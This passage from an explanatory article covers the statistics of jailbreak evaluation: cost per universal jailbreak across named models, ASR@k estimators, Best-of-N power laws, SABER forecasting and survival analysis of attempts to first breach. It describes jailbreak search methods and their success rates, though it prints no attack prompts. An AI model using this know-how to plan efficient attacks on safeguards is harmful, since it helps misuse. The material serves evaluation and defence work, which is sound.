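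4. They test the remaining candidates on all 72 requests in the domain. A candidate that succeeds on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The best-known prices from this work are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Random search found 63 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at about $58 each, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700.

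Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of searching until the first. Their imagined attacker takes candidates in random order, screens each with eight attempts, and gives those that pass a longer test of 103 attempts. The longer test is large enough to limit the chance of accepting a candidate with a true success rate of 75% to about 5%, while accepting one with a rate of 85% about 80% of the time. The estimate is then

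expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten passes the screen. The attacker makes 8 screening attempts on every candidate and 95 more on those that pass, to reach the full 103, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in fifty passes both tests and the redundancy factor is 1.5, the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66. Without the screen, every candidate would need 103 attempts and the cost would be about $386.

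The redundancy factor adjusts for successful candidates that are minor variations on one idea. The similarity of two candidates is the fraction of their distinct components that they share, ignoring components that appear in every candidate. If each has three remaining components and they share two, they have four distinct components between them, so their similarity is two out of four, or 50%. The factor equals 1 when the successful candidates share none of these components and rises as they overlap.

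This correction is questionable because a random search of a fixed pool is as likely to find one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated attacks. Redundancy matters more for an attacker with a different pool, who might lack the idea behind all ten near-copies, and for a developer, who might block them all with a single fix.

### The July 2026 results

The table gives the results for the four leading models as of mid-July 2026. The counts include any candidate that was universal in at least one domain.

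| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | From 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost per jailbreak, random search | Expected cost of the first, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |

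The last column leaves out biology for Grok and Gemini, where the search found no universal jailbreak. Wherever the search found none, the price is only a 95% lower bound. That bound is $14,200 in every such case, so it gives no basis for ranking Claude against GPT or for concluding that Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Claude's.

Even when effort is measured in one unit, the method of calculation can reverse a ranking. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. But cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four breached domains when measured by the expected cost of the first jailbreak, which is $206. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether a developer fixes cyber first or last among the four.

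The expert found universal jailbreaks at a much higher rate than random search did. About 6% of random candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. Across the ten combinations of domain and breached model, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search was therefore a fair way to find where these two models were weak, but it poorly predicted how quickly a skilled attacker would get in. The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the expert's time or the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts.

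Counting attempts alone would have missed most of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also sent both models each of the 360 harmful requests ten times without any jailbreak. At least one of the ten replies succeeded on only one request for each model, so the two had the same attack success rate over ten attempts (ASR@10). But their search for jailbreaks found universal ones for Gemini and none for GPT.

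A comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 shows why results should be broken down by domain. The expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included a similar number or more on Grok 4.5, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

The judge probably made all these counts too low. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If it missed 23.6% of every candidate's successes, a candidate that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even a candidate that always worked would usually fail. The judge can't have missed that many of the strongest candidates' successes, since ten of them passed in biology on Grok 4.3, but it may well have rejected others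 whose true success rate met the threshold.

### How far the prices depend on the method

When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to breach, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two models stayed at their lower bounds. The costs changed a lot, however. With no screening, the median cost across the five domains was $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini. Screening each candidate with eight attempts cut these to $164 and $393, while screening with thirty gave $323 and $979.

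The lower bound stayed near $14,200 throughout. For an attacker who doesn't screen candidates, that is only about 15 times the cost of breaching Grok and 4 times the cost of breaching Gemini. The true gap could be much larger, because $14,200 is a lower bound, but the evidence for FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaching a model varies more than a hundredfold depends on how the attacker searches.

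The estimated cost fell as the threshold for a universal jailbreak rose, although a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. This happened because the formula for the longer test requires 142 attempts when the threshold is 60% but only 25 when it is 90%, which makes each candidate cheaper to check. Prices calculated with different thresholds are therefore not comparable. FAR.AI says that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and are not market prices.

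The most important limit of the tests is that they excluded adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies. Every candidate was fixed in advance, apart from scripted follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time, although earlier tests had reported almost no failures.

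The $14,200 bound therefore applies only to a search through fixed attacks like those in FAR.AI's pool. An adaptive attacker might pay more or less, and the tests don't show which. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that other researchers have found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and mentions an alleged, narrower one for Claude Fable 5. Neither contradicts the bound, but both show how little can be inferred from it about attackers who use other methods.

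### Cost per successful jailbreak

A simpler measure divides effort by success. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before answering, and tested it against seven attacks that unfold over several messages. For each attack they calculated

cost per successful jailbreak = mean budget per request ÷ ASR

where ASR is the share of requests breached. They then divided this cost by the same figure for the undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B. A ratio of 5 means that each success costs the attacker five times as much as before. The ratio for their defence ranged from 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

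Effort is counted in turns for two of the attacks, whole attempts for two, search steps for two, and reformulations of the request for the seventh. Taking a ratio cancels the units but doesn't make them equivalent, so a ratio of 12 in attempts is not necessarily a bigger gain than a ratio of 6 in turns.

The ratio of 122 comes from an attack called ICON and is based on very few successes. ICON succeeded on 104 of 120 requests against the undefended model and 2 of 120 against the defended one. The success rate fell by a factor of 52, while the mean budget rose by a factor of only about 2.3, so the drop in success rate accounts for nearly all of the ratio. One more success against the defended model would have made the ratio about 81, and one fewer would have made it about 244. The 95% confidence interval for the defended model's success rate is about 0.2% to 5.9%, which corresponds to ratios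 between roughly 35 and 1,000 if the mean budget stays the same.

Averaging also hides when the breaches happen. Take two invented safeguards, each facing 100 requests with a limit of ten attempts per request:

| | Safeguard P | Safeguard Q |
|---|---|---|
| Requests breached | 50, all on the first attempt | 91, all on the tenth attempt |
| Requests never breached | 50 | 9 |
| Total attempts | 550 | 1,000 |
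| Cost per success | 11.0 attempts | 11.0 attempts |

The two costs are the same, but a casual attacker who tries once would breach half the requests on P and none on Q. An attacker with ten attempts would do much better against Q.

The number of attempts per success also depends on the limit the testers set, because each failed request counts as the full limit. If the testers raised the limit for P from ten attempts to a hundred and the same 50 requests still failed, the number of attempts per success would rise from 11 to 101, although the safeguard had not changed.

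Miah and colleagues give more informative figures for a separate attack that uses single messages. On the defended model, it succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. On the undefended model, the figures were 67.5%, 81.7% and 90.8%. The average number of attempts per request was 3.5 on the undefended model and 8.0 on the defended one, but the limit of ten attempts capped that average. Unlike the average, the success rates show that the attack's success on the defended model was still rising steeply when the testers stopped.

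## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

An attacker who has failed ten times, the limit in Miah and colleagues' tests, can go on to make a thousand or ten thousand attempts, but testers can seldom run that many for every combination of request, model and attack. Their stored results give the effort-to-breach curve only up to the number of attempts they made. To extend it, they have to assume something about the requests that have not yet produced a breach, and researchers disagree about what to assume.

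### Estimating ASR@k from stored attempts

Suppose testers make M attempts on one request, keep every result and count c successes. They want to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, where k is no larger than M. Putting the success rate c/M in place of p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates this chance on average. The curve of (1 − p)^k against p bends upwards, so an underestimate of p raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

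It is better to treat the stored attempts as a pool and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a success:

ASR@k for the request = 1 − C(M − c, k) ÷ C(M, k)

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M, and C(M − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Any k of M independent attempts are also k independent attempts, so the estimate is right on average. Testers then average the estimate over all requests. Chen and others used the formula in 2021 to score language models that write computer programs, and it is called pass@k in that field.

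With two successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives 1 − (90 × 89) ÷ (100 × 99), or 19.1%, for ten attempts. Using 2% for p in 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 18.3%. The formula only works if testers carry on after the first success. If they always stop there, c is 1 and c/M is too high on average. For a request with a p of 1% and no limit on attempts, c/M would average about 4.7%.

The same counts give the expected number of attempts to the first success. The c successes split the M − c failures into c + 1 runs, one before each success and one after the last. In a random order, every run has the same expected length, (M − c) ÷ (c + 1). Adding one for the successful attempt itself gives

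expected attempts to first success = (M + 1) ÷ (c + 1)

Four successes in 100 attempts therefore mean an expected wait of 20.2 attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, applied both formulas to 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. On two undefended open models, two attacks had similar ASR@100, between 89% and 96%. Across those models and a third, the median wait was under two attempts for one attack and between 11 and 25 for the other. These medians exclude requests on which the attack never succeeded. For such a request, the formula would give a wait of 101 attempts, whether the safeguard would fail on the 200th attempt or never.

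The results for two defences of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, show why testers need a separate count for each request. One defence instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, and 0.23% of attempts got past it. The other is a classifier that screens prompts, and 4.44% got past. Within 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the self-check failed 23 times, on 12 different requests, and the classifier failed 444 times, on 10. The classifier's failure rate per attempt was nearly twenty times higher, but the two defences failed on a similar number of requests, and the difference between 12 and 10 is too small to rank them.

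### The power law in Best-of-N jailbreaking

The formula can't predict success rates for k greater than M. Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the first widely used method for doing so in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). They submitted up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 requests, and people reviewed every reply that the automatic judge flagged. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, the success rate rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000.

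When they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic, the points for many models lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that testers fit to the data. When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) almost equals the share of requests for which every attempt has failed, so that share also falls as a power of N. The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) to a little over half its previous value.

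Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. For images and audio, they forecast the rate at 7,200 attempts, and the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. For some models, including GPT-4o, the success rate rose slightly faster than the fitted line.

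Other curves flattened because of how the test was run. The search on a request ended when the judge flagged a reply, but people later rejected some of the flags on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Those requests then counted as unbreached even though the search had stopped early.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

The law is puzzling because no single request should follow it. If a request has a 1% chance of causing a breach on each attempt, the chance of no breach is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. This exponential fall is far steeper than a cut to about half. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the data from Best-of-N Jailbreaking and found that each request followed an exponential, while the average over requests followed a power law on most models.

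This happens because requests vary in difficulty. After k attempts, an attacker has breached nearly all the requests whose p is well above 1/k and hardly any whose p is well below it, so the unbreached share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. Making ten times as many attempts lowers that threshold tenfold. If half as many requests fall below the threshold each time it drops tenfold, the unbreached share halves with each tenfold increase in attempts.

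The table shows an invented set of requests in five groups. Each entry is the share of the group that remains unbreached.

| Group | p | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of requests | 10% | 34.9% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 6.25% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
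| 6.25% | 0.001% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| **All requests** | | **64.9%** | **32.9%** | **16.4%** | **8.0%** | **2.3%** |

Each group falls exponentially, the harder ones later, but the total roughly halves at each tenfold step from 10 attempts to 10,000, which is a power law with a b of about 0.3. The average hazard also falls over time because the easy requests drop out first. The last step departs from the power law because no harder group is left to slow the fall.

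Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k, −log(ASR@k) falls as the power law k^(−b) if the density of p across requests is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild assumptions, the power law also requires a density of that form. The exponent therefore depends on the hardest requests in the test, about which a small attempt budget gives the least information. The result also explains why the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack breached every request within the budget, so the test lacked the very hard requests that produce a power law.

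This suggests forecasting from how p varies across requests instead of extending a line. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success counts of individual requests and calculated the curve from it. The fit treats a request with no successes as one whose p is probably below 1 divided by the number of attempts. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line.

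### Forecasting with SABER

In January 2026, a team mostly at Microsoft Research turned this idea into a short formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their method SABER. It assumes that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to

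p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

A small α puts many requests close to zero, where they are very hard to breach. The share still unbreached after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another Beta curve, and the average is a ratio of two known constants:

unbreached share = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

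Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, Γ(β + N) ÷ Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α). This leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The unbreached share falls as N^(−α), so α plays the part of b in the earlier law.

To estimate α and β, testers make n attempts at each request and count the successes. Under the model, the probability of c successes is

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) ÷ B(α, β)

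where B(α, β) = Γ(α) × Γ(β) ÷ Γ(α + β). This is the Beta-binomial distribution. Testers choose the α and β that make the whole set of observed counts most probable. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a small p, not of a p of exactly zero, and the number of attempts may differ between requests.

Feng and colleagues got their best forecasts in most settings from an "anchored" version, which starts from the success rate that testers have already measured. If the law holds at both n and N attempts, dividing one unbreached share by the other removes the constant in front:

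ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose, for illustration, that ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3. At 1,000 attempts, the unbreached share is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%, so the forecast success rate is 80%. At 10,000 attempts, the unbreached share is 40% × 0.01^0.3, or about 10%, so the forecast rises to 90%.

Testers can also turn the formula round to find the effort that a given success rate requires:

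N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) ÷ (1 − target rate)]^(1/α)

Reaching 95% in the example would take about 102,000 attempts. This number is far more sensitive to α than the forecast success rate is. If α were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the forecast at 10,000 attempts would drop only from 90% to 84%, but reaching 95% would take about 3.3 million attempts. Feng and colleagues remark that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies that risk grows more slowly when α is smaller.

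The tests covered three attacks, two models and two judges, with 159 requests. From 100 attempts per request, the anchored forecasts of ASR@1000 missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. Forecasts made by putting each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N missed by 12.04 points. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25 points, but the twelve results in its main table average 1.66.

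The comparison slightly favors SABER, because the simple method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. If p is 0.5%, a request has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. Five of the twelve true rates were also above 98%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be too high. SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, the same direction of error that Hughes and colleagues found for the models they breached most often.

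SABER remained accurate with less data. When Feng and colleagues used 40 requests instead of 159, its average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9. The tests of how many attempts an attacker would need did not extrapolate far beyond the data. Based on 200 attempts per request, the three forecasts for reaching a 95% success rate were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

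A forecast can also change which attack looks stronger. Best-of-N randomly alters a request, while ADV-LLM is a model trained to write text that an attacker adds to the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N began with a lower success rate than ADV-LLM. By 15 attempts it was ahead, and at 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

A Beta distribution implies that every request will fail eventually, which was not true of safeguard B. This assumption is hard to check from the data because a finite test can't distinguish a p of zero from a very small one. If some requests never fail, forecasts far beyond the tested budget may be too high.

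### Whether the power law continues

A Beta distribution always includes some requests with a p arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, first released in March, considered what happens if a strong attack leaves no such requests. They compared two formulas for the unbreached share after k attempts:

- a power law, C × k^(−ν)
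- a power law with an exponential factor, C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The constant μ depends on the most resistant requests, because e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe reply that any request can approach. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the most resistant request has a 0.1% chance of a breach per attempt, μ is about 0.001. The unbreached share starts to fall exponentially at around a thousand attempts, and a power law fitted to earlier attempts would underestimate the attacker's later success.

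Halder and colleagues fitted these formulas to results from Llama and OLMo models, with another language model as the judge. The power law generally fit the results when no attack text was added. With text from the automated searches GCG and AutoDAN, the unbreached share could fall much faster, as it did on Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even under attack. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

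Biroli replied in September, in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), that the exponential fall may come from the list of test requests. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once the attacker has breached nearly all the others, the average depends on that request alone, and the chance that a single request remains unbreached always falls exponentially with more attempts. In the invented table above, the unbreached share would drop from 2.3% at 100,000 attempts to about 0.0003% at a million, only because the list has no sixth group of harder requests.

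Biroli also rejects the fixed power law and instead treats p as log-normally distributed across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Near zero, this distribution thins out faster than any power of p, so the exponent keeps growing with more attempts. In tests with 400 requests and 10,000 altered versions of each, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, without leveling off. It then rose sharply as the hardest request came to dominate the result.

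To check the explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the same curve at first and then fell exponentially, and the fall began later in larger subsets. A finite list should produce this pattern. If the attack itself set a minimum p for all requests, the start of the fall would settle at around 1/μ attempts, however many requests the testers added.

Biroli's curve also gave better forecasts than the Beta distribution on two small Qwen models. When fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, its estimates of the share of requests still unbreached after more attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. On the smaller model, however, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only once fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbreached. The fit also used 300 replies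 to each altered version, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 replies it was used to predict. The result therefore supports the shape of Biroli's curve but does not show that testers could forecast this accurately from a small number of attempts.

The two sides used different attacks. Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and says that the theory does not cover searches such as GCG, which is one of the attacks Halder and colleagues used when they saw the exponential fall. Biroli therefore showed that a finite list of requests can produce the crossover, but not that it did so in Halder and colleagues' data. Repeating the subset test on GCG and AutoDAN prompts, with much longer lists of requests, would do much to settle whether it did.

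Such a test would need careful labels, because a judge's false alarms accumulate over attempts and would produce an exponential fall by themselves. People agreed with only 14% of the flags they checked from Biroli's main judge. With stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests were never breached, and Biroli's curve still forecast better than the Beta fit. The evidence against a fixed exponent is therefore stronger than the evidence about the cause of the crossover.

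The right curve depends on what the tester is estimating. For a fixed list of requests that a developer cares about, the curve's exponential end is accurate, because an attacker who keeps trying will eventually breach every request. It is misleading for the wider population of requests that the list represents, which probably includes harder requests than any on the list.

### When extra attempts are not new attempts

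All these forecasts assume that each attempt gives the safeguard a fresh chance to fail. Zhang and colleagues found that part of their own test broke this assumption. One of their attacks sent the same prompt every time to a model running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Its hundred attempts at each request were therefore one attempt repeated, apart from small differences in how the hardware processed them. Nothing looked wrong in the stored replies, because the model had genuinely produced each one. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 for both attacks and reran all the tests.

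The formula for ASR@k does not detect this problem. It correctly describes random selections from the stored attempts, however they were produced, but the result describes an attacker only if the attempts differ. As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median across requests, and dividing it by the number of attempts. In their corrected main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

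A sound test can still produce a low value, because a filter that blocks a prompt usually returns the same refusal each time. A high value does not prove that the attempts were independent, since two refusals that differ by one word count as distinct.

The defence determines what has to vary between attempts. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, resending that prompt does not test it again. Against such a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, 100 attempts with a fixed prompt breached 13 of 100 requests, while 100 attempts with varied wording breached 57. Against the self-check, varying the wording raised the count only from 67 to 74, which could be chance. The self-check makes its decision while generating the reply, so even an identical prompt gets a new decision each time. Setting the temperature to zero removed most of that variation. In a separate round of tests, this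 cut the number of requests breached from 59 to 16 with the self-check and from 96 to 83 on the undefended model.

An attempt can also reuse an earlier wording and draw only a new reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all wordings of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do, so the average p is 10%. Ten different wordings with one reply each give a 65% chance of a breach, but ten replies to a single random wording give only 45%, because half the time the tester has picked a wording that never works. Biroli proves that, on average, several replies to one altered prompt are never more likely to include a breach than the same number of replies to separate ones. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that altering text requests breached between 3.5 and 22 times as many of them in 500 attempts as repeating them unaltered did. A report of ASR@100 should therefore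 state how many different prompts the hundred attempts used.

Confidence intervals that assume independent attempts will be too narrow if the replies are correlated, which may happen because of the state of the service that runs the model, for example. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats repeated replies to one prompt as independent but calls this only a practical approximation.

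### Forecasting the most dangerous of many prompts

As attempts on a fixed list of requests are repeated, the overall success rate eventually depends on the requests with the smallest p. A developer about to release a model, however, has to consider the millions of different prompts that users will send. Much of the risk may come from the few prompts with the largest p, and a test of a thousand prompts may include none of them.

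In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. For each prompt they measure p, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, even when it is far below 1%. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. The logarithm of that share, plotted against the threshold, is then close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

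If Q(n) is the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds, a straight line on that plot means that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. As an invented example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p above one in a million (10^−6) and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000 (10^−4). This tenfold increase in n reduces −log₁₀ Q(n) by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 should have a p of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have found no failures.

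Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate each prompt's chance of producing a particular harmful output, which let them measure chances too small to find by sampling. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

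The extreme value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed very badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

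A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the test, and a small test may include no prompts from the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested it for misuse only against attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who learns from refusals would draw prompts from a distribution that changes with every attempt.

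## Survival analysis of the effort to first breach

The formula for ASR@k needs complete records, which many tests don't have. Testers often stop at the first breach to save money, and a test can also end early if a server crashes or the budget runs out. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death, can estimate the effort-to-breach curve from these incomplete records, up to the largest effort the testers spent.

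### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the number of the attempt that first breaches a request. The survival function S(k) is the probability that T is greater than k, meaning that the first k attempts all fail. The effort-to-breach curve is 1 − S(k), which is the same as ASR@k. The hazard h(k) is the probability that attempt k succeeds, given that the k − 1 attempts before it failed. To survive k attempts, a request has to survive each one in turn, so

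S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

If every request has the same chance p of a breach, the hazard is always p and the product becomes (1 − p)^k.

A test that ends after ten attempts without a breach is a censored observation, because T is known only to be greater than ten. Leaving such tests out makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. *PsychoPass* (2026), for example, reports on 7,525 attacks of up to eight conversation turns each. The successful 70% took 3.3 turns on average, and every failed attack used all eight. Counting the failures at eight turns each raises the average to about 4.7. That still underestimates the effort to a breach, because the failed attacks would have needed more than eight turns.

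### A curve worked out by hand

The usual way to estimate S(k) from censored data is the Kaplan-Meier method (1958). At each attempt, testers estimate the hazard by dividing the number of first breaches by the number of requests still in the test, then put that estimate into the product above. A censored request counts in the denominator until its test ends.

Suppose testers allow up to ten attempts at each of ten requests. They breach two requests on the first attempt, one on the third and one on the sixth. Testing of another ends early, after four attempts without a breach, and the remaining five produce no breach in ten attempts.

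| Attempt | Requests still in the test | First breaches | Estimated hazard | Survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2/10 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.583 |

Survival doesn't change at the other attempts. The estimated probability of a breach within ten attempts is therefore 1 − 0.583, or 41.7%.

The raw rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, which treats the request in the broken-off test as if it had stayed unbreached to the end. Leaving that test out gives 4 out of 9, or 44.4%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the request had the same chance of a later breach as the six still being tested, one of which was breached later. This adds a sixth of a breach to the four observed, giving 4.17 out of 10, or 41.7%. The assumption fails if the testers gave up on the request because it looked unusually hard. When no test ends early, the Kaplan-Meier survival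 estimate is the share of requests not yet breached.

Greenwood's formula, published in 1926, gives the uncertainty. If d requests out of n fall at an attempt, the standard error of S(k) is

S(k) × √(sum of d ÷ [n × (n − d)] over all attempts up to k)

In the example the sum is 2/80 + 1/56 + 1/30, or 0.076, so the standard error at ten attempts is 0.583 × 0.276, or 0.161. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval for survival of 0.27 to 0.90. An interval calculated this way can include impossible values. After the first attempt, for example, it runs from 0.55 to 1.05. To keep the interval between 0 and 1, statisticians often calculate it for log(−log S) and convert it back. By that method, the 95% interval for the probability of a breach within ten attempts is 18% to 77%, which is wide because ten requests are too few for a precise estimate.

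### The area under the curve

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) summarises the whole curve in a single number, the Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD). It is the sum of the probabilities of a breach by each level of effort, which is the area under the effort-to-breach curve (the paper calls this a discovery curve). In the example above, the ten values are 0.2 twice, 0.3 three times and 0.417 five times, and they add up to about 3.4. The maximum is 10, for a safeguard that always fails on the first attempt. Dividing 3.4 by ten gives 34%, the average of ASR@1 to ASR@10.

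The area gives early breaches more weight, since a breach on the first attempt raises all ten values and one on the tenth raises only the last. Safeguards P and Q had the same number of attempts per success, but their areas are 5.0 and 0.91 because all of P's breaches came on the first attempt and all of Q's on the tenth.

Like any single number, the area loses information. A safeguard that fails on 34% of requests at the first attempt and never again would also score 3.4. The area also grows with the attempt budget, so testers can compare areas only if they cover the same number of attempts.

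### Ten repeats against three small models

Topol used the Kaplan-Meier method to analyze attacks on three small open models. Each model received the same 60 requests, twenty each about misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol repeated each request word for word up to ten times, stopping at the first breach. Topol presented the study at a 2026 workshop and calls it preliminary.

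| Model | Requests breached | Survival after 5 attempts | Survival after 10 attempts | Reported median attempts to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 |

Every test without a breach ran for the full ten attempts, so survival at ten attempts is one minus the attack success rate. Survival analysis therefore left the success rate unchanged, but it showed when the breaches happened. Of the 31 breaches of Phi-3 Mini, 26 came in the first five attempts.

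Topol compared the curves with log-rank tests, which compare the number of breaches in each group at each attempt with the number expected if the groups shared one curve. Phi-3 Mini differed clearly from both other models (p < 0.0001), while Llama and Qwen did not differ detectably (p = 0.48). The results for single categories are less certain. Topol describes Qwen as more resistant than Llama to requests for general harm (p = 0.037), because Llama failed on four of twenty requests and Qwen on none. An exact test on those totals gives p ≈ 0.11, and the comparison was one of nine such comparisons.

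Possible errors by the judge add more doubt about the results for the two stronger models. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human labels on 76.5% of 749 replies. Qwen's four breaches came from at most 600 replies, so a false positive rate of 0.7% could have produced all of them.

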